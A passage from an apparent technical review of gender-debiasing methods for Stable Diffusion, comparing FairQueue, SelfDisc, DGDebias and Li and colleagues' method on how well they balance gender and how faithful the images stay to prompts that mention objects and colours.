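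FairQueue, a remedy for the quality loss from ITI-GEN's learned tokens, uses the plain prompt for the first fifth of the steps, then switches to the learned tokens and strengthens the U-Net's attention to them. The benefit over ITI-GEN depended on the attribute. For "high cheekbones", a measure of unequal shares fell from .318 to .005, and a measure of distance from a reference set of pictures, where lower is better, fell from 86.4 to 79.7. For gender, both methods balanced the shares equally well, and the distance barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.3. ITI-GEN's tokens thus seem to reduce quality only slightly for gender but more for some facial features.

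Teo and colleagues measured these effects on a debiased Stable Diffusion, but they did not test any of the three main methods. The closest to what they tested is the version of fairness finetuning that trains five soft tokens, which changed the pictures more than training the text encoder or the U-Net did. This version may not cause the same damage, because its training includes losses that keep pictures realistic and similar to the originals.

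### Objects and colours that carry gender cues

A prompt can also suggest a sex through clothing or objects. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, AAAI 2026) studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In CLIP's embedding space, "pink" was close to pictures of women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to pictures of men. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding a scarf to the prompt sharply increased the gender skew for assistants, and adding a briefcase reduced it for secretaries. Adding a green hat increased the skew for several office jobs but not for farmers or guards.

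They then tested three existing debiasing methods, SelfDisc, DGDebias and FairQueue, on 36 occupations, with 200 pictures per prompt. SelfDisc edits concepts inside the U-Net, and DGDebias steers generation towards a target distribution. The table shows averages. A lower skew is better, and a higher match means the picture fits the prompt better.

| | Skew, occupation only | Match, occupation only | Skew, with object or colour | Match, with object or colour |
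|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | .69 | .74 | .69 | .63 |
| SelfDisc | .62 | .61 | .61 | .58 |
| DGDebias | .68 | .64 | .73 | .62 |
| FairQueue | .03 | .33 | .04 | .45 |
| Li and colleagues' method | .04 | .68 | .04 | .62 |

Li and colleagues see this as evidence that current methods fail on more complex prompts. The averages only partly support this, because SelfDisc and DGDebias had hardly reduced the skew for plain occupations either. Results for some individual occupations are stronger evidence. With DGDebias, the skew for CEOs rose from .04 with plain prompts to .61 when the prompts included objects or colours. With SelfDisc, the skew for mechanics rose from .09 to .42. FairQueue kept the sexes balanced, but many of its pictures no longer showed the requested occupation.

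The comparison did not include Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias or fairness finetuning, so it is unclear how they behave with such prompts. VersusDebias could have a particular problem because it prepares its additions for each occupation in advance, and a list that balances images of assistants in general may not balance images of assistants in pink hats.

Li and colleagues' own method removes the gender component from the text vectors of words such as "pink" and "hat", then adds some of it back during denoising to keep the sexes balanced. Removing too much causes a different error. When they removed the "woman" component from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", Stable Diffusion drew a hat but no person. They attribute this to the "woman" vector also encoding the concept of a human being.
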